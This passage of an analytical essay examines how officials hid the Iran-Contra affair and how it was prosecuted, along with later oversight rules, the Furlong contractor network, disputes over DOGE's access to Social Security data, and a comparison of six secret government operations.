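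On 13 November Reagan said on television that all the deliveries together "could easily fit into a single cargo plane" and that the sales had broken no laws. Peter Wallison, the White House counsel, had objected that nobody had confirmed the sales were legal. That evening he asked Charles Cooper, the Justice Department lawyer responsible for the question, how long he had been working on it, and Cooper said "about a day." At a press conference on 19 November Reagan denied that any third country had been involved. The White House had to issue a correction because Donald Regan had already told reporters about Israel's involvement.

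The NSC staff had been preparing chronologies of the sales, and one described the HAWK cargo as oil-drilling equipment. On 20 November Poindexter, Casey, Meese, North and others met to prepare Casey's testimony to the intelligence committees. The draft said the CIA had not known until January 1986 that its airline had carried missiles. North broadened this to say that "no one" in the government had known.

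Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, stopped that version from reaching Congress. He had just learned that Charles Hill, an aide to Shultz, had notes from November 1985 recording that McFarlane told Shultz about the missiles in advance. The oil-drilling story reminded Sofaer of drug dealers calling their goods "shirts". He telephoned the Justice Department, got a vague assurance, and kept calling until he reached Cooper. He and Cooper both said they would resign if Casey gave the false testimony. Casey dropped the sentence, but he still didn't tell the committees that the administration had taken part in the shipment, or that there was a finding meant to approve it afterwards.

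### The weekend search

On 21 November Reagan agreed that Meese should establish the facts. Meese chose three political appointees to help him, and nobody secured the NSC's files. That afternoon Meese called Poindexter to ask for documents. Poindexter's staff brought Poindexter the signed finding of December 1985, and he destroyed it. According to the Levin Center, Poindexter warned North that the search was coming, and North and his secretary, Fawn Hall, then altered and shredded papers.

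They missed North's April paper on the diversion. On 22 November two of Meese's assistants, William Bradford Reynolds and John Richardson, found it while looking through North's files for material on the HAWK flight, and they told Meese over lunch. The next day North admitted the diversion to Meese and added that if it did not come out, the only other problem was "the Nov. Hawks deal".

On 24 November Meese told Reagan's senior advisers that the HAWK flight might have been illegal but that Reagan had not known of it. Two days earlier Shultz had told Meese that Reagan said he had known. Again, nobody at the meeting contradicted Meese. Shultz told Hill afterwards that they were "rearranging the record".

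Meese announced the diversion on 25 November, and Poindexter resigned. Meese also repeated to reporters that Reagan had not known of the HAWK flight until February 1986. The Independent Counsel concluded that Meese had been building a case for Reagan's deniability. At North's trial, Meese accepted a defence lawyer's description of his inquiry as an effort to gather information and protect the president, which supports that view. In his favour, he made the diversion public within three days of learning about it, though it was also the part of the affair that was easiest to separate from Reagan.

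### The messages that came back

North and Poindexter had also left an electronic trail on PROFS, the White House's computer message system. Poindexter had set up a private channel called "Private Blank Check" so that the two could exchange messages without other NSC staff screening them. Between 22 and 29 November, 736 messages disappeared from North's file and 5,012 from Poindexter's, according to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*. The Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Erased 5,000 Computer Files, Jury Told* reported a White House computer specialist's testimony that North deleted 732 messages on the first day, leaving one, and that Poindexter was logged on for 15 hours on 24 November, starting at 4.30 in the morning.

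Deleting a message removed it from the user's own file but not from the backup tapes, which the White House Communications Agency made in case of accidental loss and routinely kept for two weeks. "We thought when we deleted them from our own files, that they disappeared," an official told the Los Angeles Times (1987). When the scandal broke, the agency held on to the tapes from 15 November onwards, so investigators could read the two men's files as they stood before most of the deletions.

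Poindexter's instruction to "generate a cover story" was one of these messages. People wrote them casually, not for the formal record, and prosecutors used them at both men's trials. The recovery also depended on timing, because if the diversion had come out a month after the deletions, the agency would probably have followed its routine and no longer had the tapes.

### What each inquiry could see

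The Tower Commission reported first, in February 1987. North and Poindexter refused to answer its questions, so it reconstructed much of what they did from the recovered messages, as the Los Angeles Times' *AFTERMATH OF THE TOWER REPORT* (1987) described. The commission found that Reagan "clearly didn't understand the nature of this operation" and blamed his loose management as well as the NSC staff. That conclusion fitted the evidence it had, since messages between North and Poindexter naturally showed those two at the centre and Weinberger had told it less than he knew.

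The House and Senate each set up a select committee, and the committees held joint hearings from May 1987. They questioned 28 witnesses in public and four more in closed session. Most people wanted to know whether Reagan had approved the diversion. Poindexter answered that "the buck stops here with me". The majority report severely criticized Casey and Meese and concluded that Reagan had tolerated the climate in which the scandal developed.

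The committees had serious gaps in their evidence. Casey died the day after the hearings opened. The committees accepted redacted extracts from Reagan's diary, and critics thought them too deferential. They had Hill's notes of Meese's interview with Shultz but never asked Meese why he had contradicted Shultz during it. They did not have Weinberger's or Regan's notes of the 24 November meeting.

Eight of the eleven Republicans on the two committees signed the minority report. They had the same evidence as the majority and disagreed mainly about the law and how much the episode mattered. They defended the president's powers, blamed the affair on mistakes of judgement, and saw no administration-wide cover-up.

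Later evidence undermined that last finding. The Independent Counsel had a grand jury and several more years, and he obtained the notes that senior officials had kept for themselves. Hill's most revealing notes came to light in 1990 and 1991, Weinberger's in late 1991 and Regan's in 1992. They showed that cabinet members had known far more about the arms sales than they had admitted.

Walsh concluded that Iran-Contra was an effort by the executive branch to evade congressional oversight, not a rogue operation. He believed Reagan's senior advisers had joined in a strategy to make scapegoats of McFarlane, Poindexter and North. He found no credible evidence that Reagan had committed a crime and could not prove that Reagan knew of the diversion.

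The notes are strong evidence that senior officials heard a false account and did not correct it, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a strategy, since each man had his own reasons to keep quiet. Regan said he had not wanted to be the one to break the silence. Shultz told Walsh's office that he had believed his testimony when he gave it, and Walsh decided that a jury might reasonably believe him. Weinberger's lawyer, Robert Bennett, called the report "a work of fiction" (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

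### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

Walsh's main charge, brought in March 1988 against North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim, was conspiracy to defraud the United States. The statute makes it a crime to agree to defraud the government "in any manner or for any purpose". In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924) the Supreme Court held that this covers both cheating the government of money and obstructing a lawful function of government "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest".

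Prosecutors therefore have to show both interference with a lawful function and deceit. The defendants in *Hammerschmidt* had circulated handbills urging people to defy the wartime draft law, and the Court threw out their convictions because open defiance is not fraud.

Walsh said the four men had interfered with the government in three ways. They had secretly supported the contras, which obstructed Congress's control of spending and its oversight of covert action. North and Poindexter had used their offices to build a fund that they and their partners controlled. By overcharging Iran, the group had also endangered Reagan's attempt to free the hostages.

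This approach avoided most of the argument over the Boland Amendments. Courts had already held that a conspiracy to defraud didn't have to break any other criminal law, and prosecutors had relied on that principle in *United States v. Haldeman*. Under Walsh's theory, the crime was the lying that kept Congress from knowing what North was doing, whether or not the amendments prohibited it.

North asked the trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, to dismiss the charge. In November 1988 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting North, which Gesell called "unprecedented". Gesell refused to dismiss the charge. He ruled that the indictment described a well-established offence, and pointed to the hidden profits and the information kept from Congress. He had also reviewed the grand jury evidence and found "ample probable cause".

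Walsh overstated Gesell's ruling when he wrote that it "established as a matter of law" that the alleged conduct was criminal. Gesell was one trial judge deciding whether a charge could go to a jury, and no appeals court reviewed his decision. But it was the only ruling on the question, and it followed a long line of cases.

### Why no jury heard it

A defendant is entitled to use secret information at trial if it is relevant to his defence. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve substitutes for that information, such as a summary or an agreed statement of fact. But if the attorney general refuses to release something the judge considers necessary, the judge may have to dismiss the charge.

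Walsh told the administration that he could try the conspiracy charge if it declassified a small amount of material. It refused, and he had no way to appeal. In January 1989 he dropped the conspiracy charge against North and a related charge that the diversion was theft of government money. Later that year he dropped the broad conspiracy charge against Poindexter too, but kept a narrower charge of conspiring to hide things from Congress.

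Walsh insisted that the material was not really secret. The administration had a legitimate duty to protect intelligence, and outsiders cannot check which side was right about particular documents. Still, the attorney general should not have had the power to end an independent counsel's prosecution by withholding evidence, because Congress had provided for independent counsels to keep attorneys general from controlling the prosecution of their own colleagues.

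The same power ended the case against Fernandez. A judge ruled that certain classified information was relevant to Fernandez's defence, but Attorney General Richard Thornburgh blocked its disclosure. The judge then dismissed all the charges in November 1989, and an appeals court upheld his rulings.

### Immunity and the reversals

The Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse to incriminate himself. Congress can compel him to testify by granting immunity, which bars prosecutors from using his testimony or anything derived from it against him. In May and June 1987 the committees gave immunity to North, Poindexter and Hakim, over Walsh's objection. John Nields, chief counsel of the House committee, later explained that the failures mattered more to the political system than to the criminal justice system.

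Walsh tried to collect his evidence before the televised testimony. He doubled his staff when congressional leaders told him that immunity was likely, according to the National Archives. He also sealed witnesses' earlier statements with the court to show that they predated the testimony.

In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts: aiding the obstruction of Congress, destroying documents and accepting an illegal gratuity. In April 1990 another jury convicted Poindexter on all five counts against him. Appeals judges set aside North's convictions in July 1990 and Poindexter's in November 1991 because trial witnesses had heard the immunised testimony, which might have shaped what they said. The judges did not find either man innocent.

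This standard is very hard for prosecutors to meet when tens of millions of people have watched the hearings. It also lets a friendly witness help the defendant. Before Poindexter's trial, North said he could no longer separate what he had seen himself from what he had learned by watching Poindexter testify. North claimed he had seen Poindexter tear up a piece of paper but had not known it was the 1985 finding. Judge Harold Greene found this "inherently incredible", but the appeals court reversed Poindexter's convictions.

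Poindexter also changed his defence. He had told Congress he kept the diversion from Reagan to protect him, but at trial his lawyers argued that Reagan had approved his actions. Poindexter did not testify, but he obtained seven hours of videotaped testimony from Reagan. Prosecutors could not use what Poindexter had told Congress, so they could not confront him with the change.

### Fourteen defendants

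Walsh charged 14 people, and 11 were convicted, four by juries and seven through guilty pleas. On 24 December 1992 President George Bush pardoned six people, two of whom had not yet stood trial. The table sorts the results in the Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* by whether the defendant had been a government official during the affair.

| Result | Officials | Private participants |
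|---|---|---|
| Conviction stood, no pardon | None | Channell, Clines, Hakim, Miller, Secord |
| Convicted, then reversed on appeal | North, Poindexter | None |
| Convicted, then pardoned | Abrams, Fiers, George, McFarlane | None |
| Pardoned before trial | Clarridge, Weinberger | None |
| Case dismissed over classified evidence | Fernandez | None |

Every official charged eventually had their conviction reversed, received a pardon or had their case dismissed. The private participants' convictions stood, though most of them received only probation. Thomas Clines, who had bought the contras' weapons, was the only defendant to serve a prison sentence, for tax offences.

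Weinberger's trial was less than two weeks away when Bush pardoned him, and the pardon prevented it. Weinberger's lawyers had indicated that they would call Bush as a witness, and Walsh had learned that month that Bush had kept a diary as vice president and failed to hand it over. Bush therefore had a personal interest in whether the trial took place, though this doesn't prove why he issued the pardon.

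### Policy dispute or crime?

When Bush granted the pardons, he said the prosecutions reflected the criminalisation of policy differences. This argument is strongest against the conspiracy charge. Congress could have attached criminal penalties to the Boland Amendments but did not, and Walsh used a general fraud statute to prosecute conduct that the amendments left unpunished. Every administration keeps some things from Congress, and a prosecutor with a broad idea of deceit might prosecute an official who gave a careful but incomplete answer at a hearing.

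The requirement of deceit answers much of this. Reagan could have announced that the Boland Amendments did not bind his staff and fought Congress over it, and no one could have called that fraud. North and Poindexter instead denied in letters to Congress that the work was happening, and an official can know that such a denial is false without resolving subtle questions about executive power.

The critics' argument also fits poorly with the cases Walsh completed. McFarlane, Abrams and Fiers pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and a jury convicted George of lying to it. Prosecutors accused Weinberger of lying about what he knew and whether he had kept notes. He had opposed the Iran sales from the beginning, so it is hard to see his indictment as punishment for supporting the policy.

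The case against the way Walsh pursued Weinberger is stronger. Walsh offered Weinberger a misdemeanour plea in return for the full truth about the alleged cover-up. Weinberger said he refused because he would not plead falsely or give false testimony about others (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Walsh's office then brought a second indictment on 30 October 1992, four days before the election in which Bush lost the presidency, and the judge dismissed it in December. Whatever the reason for the date, bringing a new charge in the last week of a campaign was poor judgement when the trial was still two months away.

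## The rules made afterwards, and two later tests of them

Most of the laws that Congress passed in response to Watergate and Iran-Contra either required officials to keep records or assigned investigations to someone outside the chain of command. At the end of 2026, the rules on recording covert action were still in force, but the law on independent prosecutors had lapsed and the president had far more power over the remaining investigators than Congress had intended.

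### Campaign money

Gordon Liddy's operation ran on $199,000 in cash, which the campaign's finance staff could hand over without a public trace. In 1974 Congress limited what one person could give a candidate, banned cash contributions above $100 and created the Federal Election Commission to enforce the rules. These changes would make it hard for a campaign today to build up that much untraceable cash.

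But the law covers only money meant to influence federal elections, so it would not have applied to the Saudi gifts for the contras or to Carl Channell's tax-exempt fund. A campaign can also disclose a payment to a consultant without revealing what the consultant does. The commission is also easy to disable, because it needs four votes to open an investigation. From May 2025 through the end of that year, it had fewer than four members.

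### Presidential records

Until the 1970s a president's papers were his own property. After Nixon resigned, he reached an agreement that would eventually have let him destroy his tapes. Congress overrode it with a special law in 1974, and the Presidential Records Act of 1978 made the records of later presidents public property.

Reagan was the first president the Presidential Records Act covered, and his national security adviser destroyed a signed finding. The act relies on the president and his staff to preserve their own papers while they are in office. It has no criminal penalties, so prosecutors had to charge North with destroying documents under an older statute.

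The Justice Department now holds that the act is void. *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power* (Eddington, 2026) describes an opinion of 1 April 2026 by T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Gaiser argued that Congress may demand information from a president only for a specific legislative purpose, and that a permanent duty to keep and surrender records serves no such purpose. He also argued that Congress cannot regulate the presidency like an agency because it did not create the presidency, and he applied this to the president's immediate staff.

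A president can act on such an opinion without a court's agreement, because presidents claim a power not to enforce laws they consider unconstitutional. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld the 1974 law on Nixon's papers, which counts against Gaiser's opinion. But that law dealt with the existing papers of one former president, while the 1978 act binds every president in advance.

Gaiser accepted that Congress can still issue targeted subpoenas, as Eddington points out. These are not much help against an off-the-books operation, because a committee has to suspect something before it can write one, and by then the staff may have destroyed the papers.

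### Prosecutors and presidents

In October 1973 Nixon had the first Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, fired. Two months later Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill to make the whole Justice Department independent of the president. William Saxbe, the attorney general, told Ervin's subcommittee that this would require a constitutional amendment, and the bill never reached a vote.

In 1978 Congress settled for a narrower law, the independent counsel statute, which let the attorney general remove a counsel only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in 1988. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting alone, argued that prosecution is an executive power and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president.

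The statute gave Walsh no way to overcome an attorney general who withheld secret evidence or a president who issued pardons. It also produced long, expensive investigations with little supervision. Republicans resented Walsh's investigation, Democrats resented Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton, and Congress let the law lapse in 1999. Attorneys general have since appointed special counsels under the department's own regulations, which they can rewrite. Congress also changed its own practice without passing a law. According to the Levin Center, after courts reversed convictions Walsh had won, Congress for years gave no immunity to hearing witnesses.

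On 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. United States* that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for exercising his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for private ones. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a president who feared prosecution by his successor would hesitate to act. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision put the president above the law.

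Roberts also held that Trump was absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials about investigations, and that courts may not examine a president's motives in deciding whether an act was official. On that reasoning, it would be very hard today to prosecute Nixon for his order of 23 June 1972 to have the CIA hold back the FBI, although the evidence of that order did more than any other to end his presidency.

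The ruling gives aides no immunity, but a president can pardon them. The ruling may also have weakened one reason for deniability. A president who cannot be prosecuted has less need of the protection Poindexter tried to give Reagan, though he might still fear voters or impeachment.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from inside, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Congress put inspectors general in a dozen agencies in 1978 and later added many more. The CIA already had one, but its director chose him, and the Iran-Contra committees thought his office had lacked the staff and persistence to find the important facts. In 1989 Congress required that the president appoint the CIA's inspector general and the Senate confirm the choice. The director can still stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must explain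 the decision to the intelligence committees.

Neither law covered the White House, where officials had organised the Plumbers and Iran-Contra. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an inspector general inside the Executive Office of the President would be unconstitutional, even one under the president's control. Eddington stresses that this view came from President Clinton's lawyers, not the present administration. Representative Jamie Raskin's Protecting Our Democracy Act, reintroduced in May 2026, would create the post despite that opinion.

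On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. A 2022 law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he had given neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. The administration argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officers at will and that Congress cannot make him wait.

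In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could send the notice and remove them again 30 days later. The law can therefore delay an inspector general's removal and force the president to give a reason, but it cannot prevent the removal.

### The power to dismiss

For 91 years the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the members of some agencies from dismissal without cause. It ended that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority reasoned, according to DLA Piper (2026), that the Constitution gives the president the executive power and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws, so he must be able to supervise and remove the officers who carry them out. The Congressional Research Service's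 *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably reaches other commissions that sue in federal court, make binding rules and decide claims. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently and did not let Trump remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook.

Supporters such as Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, say the Constitution gives this power to any president, whatever his party. Their argument has some force for hidden operations, since Iran-Contra was partly a failure of presidential control, and making officials answer to the president is supposed to make him answerable for what they do. Critics fear that the president will use the power to block investigations of himself. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* predicts that he will gain control over the regulators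 of banking, communications and campaign finance, among others.

The change also matters for whistleblowers. Hal Knight lost his Air Force career after objecting to the false Cambodia reports. Under a 1978 law, civilian employees in a similar position can take disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel and appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025. The Supreme Court had also let him dismiss a member of the board before it decided *Slaughter*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A federal employee can still complain about a secret White House project, but the president can now dismiss at will the people who receive the complaint.

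### Covert action after 1991

Congress wrote the intelligence act of 1991 with Iran-Contra in mind. The act requires the president to put a finding in writing, or to do so within 48 hours if an emergency forces him to decide orally. A finding cannot authorise anyone to break the law, nor can it approve something officials have already done, a rule that would have invalidated the finding of December 1985.

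The president must name every agency that will take a significant part, so nobody can still argue that the NSC staff is exempt. He must also state whether he will use a third party outside the government's control to pay for the operation or carry it out. This requirement covers donors such as the Saudis, and it would make it much harder to leave out a company like Secord's.

The act has gaps, some of them deliberate. President Bush refused to sign the first version in 1990 because it treated a request to a foreign government or private citizen as covert action, and Congress dropped that provision. A president who gives no advance notice still only has to inform Congress "in a timely fashion", the phrase that had caused trouble in 1986. Congress also excluded intelligence gathering and "traditional" military activities from the definition of covert action, so an official who can describe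 his project as either one doesn't need a finding.

### The Furlong network

Michael Furlong, a civilian Defense Department official who worked on military information campaigns, tested that gap in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In March 2010 the New York Times reported that he had used a programme to gather information about the region's politics and culture as cover for a network of private spies. The contractors, some of them former CIA and special forces officers, collected reports on where militants were and passed them to military units and intelligence officials, who could use the reports for strikes.

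Lockheed Martin managed the contract, which was worth about $22 million. One subcontractor was Duane Clarridge, the former CIA officer who had found an airline for the HAWK missiles in 1985 and whom Bush had pardoned before trial.

Congress had appropriated the money, and the work had a contract and a budget line. Like the Menu bombing, it was off the books because its description was false. Pentagon rules barred the military from hiring contractors as spies, so the reports were called "atmospherics", meaning general background on local conditions. The CIA objected, but military officers kept using the network for weeks after the newspaper exposed it.

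That October the Times reported on an internal Pentagon inquiry, which had concluded that Furlong ran an unauthorised intelligence operation and misled senior generals about its legality. Furlong said senior officers had approved his work. Both could be true, since the generals could have approved the work based on a false description of it. They also wanted the reports, which gave them a motive not to ask questions.

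Overseers had no presidential finding to compare with the work, and the law probably didn't require one if this was intelligence gathering for a war. The 1991 act closed the gap that North had used, but it gave Congress no way to notice a spy network inside an information contract.

### The Social Security data

The second case concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created openly by executive order on 20 January 2025 to make government technology more efficient. The dispute is about whether its staff made and shared copies of personal data that nobody supervised.

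DOGE staff soon arrived at the Social Security Administration and asked for its records. According to the court opinions excerpted in Reason's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026), career officials resigned after a standoff, and a new acting head gave DOGE access. Two unions and a retirees' group sued. On 20 March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland, Ellen Hollander, temporarily barred DOGE staff from seeing personal data, and in April she issued a longer injunction. The Supreme Court suspended that injunction on 6 June.

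Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, made his allegation that August. *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), written by his lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, describes how DOGE staff obtained a live copy of Numident, the database of everything people submit when they apply for a Social Security card. On 10 June, four days after the Supreme Court's order, a DOGE-aligned employee asked for a cloud environment to hold the data. The request soon grew to include full administrative control of that environment.

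A career official assessed the risk and warned that unauthorised access to the database would have a "catastrophic impact". He noted that the developers' control over the system meant they could open it to the public, intentionally or not. He recommended that they avoid using real data, work with the agency's infrastructure division and get a formal security authorisation.

On 25 June Michael Russo, a former chief information officer whom Borges's lawyers describe as DOGE-affiliated, approved the transfer. On 15 July Aram Moghaddassi, who had come from DOGE and was now the agency's chief information officer, signed a provisional authorisation. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and that he accepted "all risks".

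Agency policy required the chief information officer to decide on a request this dangerous, and Moghaddassi signed the decision. His signature left a record of who approved it, whereas in the Cambodia case officers burned the true record. Borges complained that the sign-off was no check because Moghaddassi was approving a project for his own group. An agency employee told Borges that Moghaddassi owned two cloud accounts that the infrastructure division did not manage. Borges said nobody outside the group could tell who was using the data. He alleged a serious risk but did not claim to know of a theft.

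### The agency's denial

The agency's commissioner, Bisignano (2025), rejected the allegation in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. He wrote that the data was on a secured server, which had historically held it and which the agency monitored continuously. He said the agency had followed its normal process and had no "private cloud", and that nobody had leaked, hacked or improperly shared the database.

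The two men may have been describing the same server. The risk assessment concerned a "Virtual Private Cloud", a separate section within the agency's own Amazon system, and Borges did not say that the data had left that system. They disagree about who was monitoring it. Bisignano's general assurance does not address the evidence that the accounts were self-administered. But Borges relied on documents and what colleagues told him because, by his own account, he had no access to the environment. An independent inspection of the access logs might settle the matter.

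### What the government corrected

On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record" in the Maryland case. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent it to the appeals court five days later. The department said the agency had believed its earlier statements when it made them, but had since found several problems in DOGE's work during March 2025:

- On 3 March a team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser. The agency thinks it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but could not open it.
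- From 7 to 17 March team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved. It does not know what they shared or whether the data is still there.
- On the morning of 24 March, four days after the judge's order, a team member searched Numident for personal data.
- That same day a team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political advocacy group that wanted to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in certain states.

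The agency also gave two team members new access to personal data after the order. One never used it. The other had it for two months, and the agency could not tell whether he had looked at anything.

The 24 March search fits another of Borges's allegations, that someone ordered staff to restore access for two DOGE employees the day after the court's order. But the department did not mention such an instruction or address the June copy of Numident. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a newsletter from American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, goes too far in claiming that the filing "seemingly confirmed" the cloud allegation.

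Steve Vladeck, a law professor, counted six material misrepresentations in what the government had told the court. The agency told the Justice Department about its concerns on 10 December 2025. Yet on 6 January Bisignano wrote to senators that nobody had accessed Numident "in any unauthorized manner", according to a letter to him from Whitehouse and Wyden (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with a search of the database while a court order forbade it.

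The Finance Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat jointly demanded an explanation. In reply, Bisignano (2026) wrote that a search of emails and forensic copies of the hardware had produced no evidence that data reached the advocacy group. He said that a former acting chief information officer had signed the agreement and had left, along with others, by June 2025 as part of a change of leadership. This may be a good answer about March, but it does not explain the Numident copy, because Russo and Moghaddassi gave their approvals after Bisignano had taken office and after those departures.

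### The thumb drive and other open questions

A second whistleblower made a more alarming claim, which Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2026) relays from the Washington Post. A former DOGE engineer allegedly told colleagues at a government contractor that he had two Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and wanted to use the data at the company. He allegedly told one colleague that he expected a presidential pardon if his actions turned out to be illegal. The complaint does not allege that he managed to upload anything.

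The engineer denied wrongdoing through his lawyer, and the company said a two-day internal inquiry had found nothing to support the claim. The agency told NPR that everyone involved had refuted it (*The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*, 2026). The Post could not independently confirm the claim. The agency's inspector general opened a review in March 2026.

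So no one has proved that an outsider obtained Numident, that the advocacy group received Social Security data, or that the thumb drive existed. No court has decided whether DOGE's access was lawful. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit cancelled the injunction, holding that it had to follow the Supreme Court's earlier order. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* reports that the majority called the government's corrections "alarming" but said it had to judge the case on the record from 2025. Judge Robert King, dissenting, thought the government no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt.

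The offices Congress relies on for such questions have been slow. The GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, was still working on its review in March 2026 and would not say when it would finish. The agency referred the voter agreement to the Office of Special Counsel as a possible breach of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity. But in July, Whitehouse and Wyden complained that the agency had given Congress only heavily redacted papers about the referrals.

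The lawsuit has produced more, including sworn statements that officials had to give about who had access. Lawyers have a duty to correct such statements when they turn out to be false, whereas nobody corrected the Pentagon's false report to the Senate in 1973 until a witness came forward. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that in June 2026 Hollander refused to withdraw an order letting the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE staff had defied her. In November American Oversight filed its own suit for senior officials' emails about Numident, the cloud environment and the risk assessments.

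## What the cases have in common, and where they differ

Six operations between 1969 and 1986 are well enough documented to compare. The table shows the time from the first raid, wiretap, break-in or arms delivery to the disclosure that ended the secrecy. For the contra supply operation, the count starts with the October 1984 ban.

| | Menu bombing | White House wiretaps | Plumbers | Watergate burglary | Contra supply | Iran arms sales |
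|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or ban | None | None | Hoover's objections in 1970, a partial cause | None | Boland Amendment | US policy against arming Iran; two cabinet secretaries objected |
| Authority claimed | Nixon's order | Nixon's order to find a leak | National security; Ehrlichman's written approval | Mitchell's approval, which he denied | Superiors' approval; a claim that the ban did not cover the NSC staff | Two findings, neither covering the diversion |
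| Money | Military budget | FBI budget | $5,000 in private cash | $199,000 in campaign cash | Foreign and private gifts, later Iranian money | Iranian payments |
| Staff | Regular crews, with at least 96 pilots and navigators on the first night | FBI agents, number unknown | Four in the unit, three recruited burglars | About eight | NSC staff and more than 20 private employees | NSC and CIA staff, Secord and Hakim |
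| Concealment | False coordinates, burned papers | No entry in the FBI's index | Cut-outs, a staged search for drugs | Cash, then perjury and payments for silence | Shell companies, false answers to Congress | No notice to Congress, a company as cut-out |
| Exposure | A former officer's letter, then a Senate hearing | An FBI official's tip, then an FBI inquiry | Dean's talks with prosecutors | A night guard | The loss of an aircraft | A Lebanese magazine |
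| Time until exposure | 4 years 4 months | About 4 years | 19 months | 3 weeks (9 months for the cover-up) | 2 years | 14 months |
| Consequences | Committee rejected an impeachment article | Helped end Ellsberg's trial | Ellsberg's trial ended; Ehrlichman convicted | Nixon resigned; senior aides convicted | 14 people charged over both Iran-Contra operations; no official's conviction stood | See contra supply |

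The Menu bombing had by far the most known participants of the six cases and stayed secret longest, while the Watergate burglary, with about eight, stayed secret for three weeks. This runs against the usual assumption that a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. Six cases can't establish a trend, but the kind of work probably mattered more than the number of people. The bomber crews were doing their usual jobs from their usual base, whereas the burglars were in somebody else's office at night.

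Exposure also came too late to stop half of these operations. The Menu raids, the wiretaps and the Fielding break-in had all ended before they were exposed. The philosopher David Coady has argued that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, and *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) develops this point.

The penalties had little to do with the harm. Operation Menu dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on Cambodia and led to one failed impeachment article, while the Watergate burglary led to a president's resignation. In Harvard Gazette's *Is there anything to learn about Watergate* (2022), the historian Garrett Graff argues that prosecutors, Congress and other institutions were all needed to force Nixon out. Those institutions never all acted against the Cambodia bombing.

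### Does a refusal come first?

The idea that such units form after a regular agency refuses comes mostly from the Plumbers, and it only partly explains even that case. As far as the record shows, nobody asked an agency to burgle the Democrats, so none had refused. In other cases, the FBI agreed to the wiretaps, the Air Force flew the Menu raids, and Weinberger's department supplied the missiles for Iran even though he had argued against the sales.

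The contra operation followed a refusal by Congress, not by the agencies, which had been working with the contras until Congress stopped them. The clearest example of an agency's refusal leading to off-the-books work is a smaller case, in which Dean turned to Kalmbach soon after Walters refused to use CIA money for the Watergate defendants.

The table better fits a different rule, that officials hid their work when they expected someone with the right to object, usually Congress, to do so. If an agency was willing to do the work, its own staff did it and falsified or withheld the records. If the agency was unwilling or the law barred it, the White House looked for other people.

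Even this rule needs some caution, because many refusals presumably end the matter, though nobody has counted how many. In 1983, for example, the Defense Department refused to give the CIA free equipment for the contras, and the plan failed.

### Does private or foreign money loosen control?

The contra operation is the best evidence that secrecy makes an operation harder for its own sponsors to supervise. Secord and Hakim hid their mark-ups from the contras and took a profit on a cargo that had lost money. North could give them orders about flights, but he could hardly send a government auditor to Geneva to check their accounts, and the foreign donors were no better able to check them.

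But similar abuses occurred in Yellow Fruit, a secret Army unit funded with public money. The Fielding burglary was paid for with private cash, yet the burglars received little more than their expenses.

Whether anyone audits the money seems to matter more than where it comes from. Outside money is easier to keep from auditors, but superiors can also choose not to look, as Stans did when his treasurer asked about Liddy's cash.

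Outside money also gives the people handling it a reason to overcharge when they can keep some of it, as they did in the Iran sales. An auditor might have caught the overcharging, and a fixed fee would have removed much of the incentive for it.

### Do borrowed official resources leave traces?

Off-the-books operations usually leave traces, though the traces seldom expose them. The CIA kept copies of the photographs from Hunt's scouting trip for about twenty months without volunteering them. White House backup tapes preserved North and Poindexter's messages, but investigators used them after the scandal had broken. Rochvarg notes that the jury in the Watergate conspiracy trial heard thirty of Nixon's tapes. Nobody outside the White House could have used those tapes to discover the burglary.

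Once somebody had a reason to look for them, such records connected senior people to acts they had denied or blamed on subordinates.

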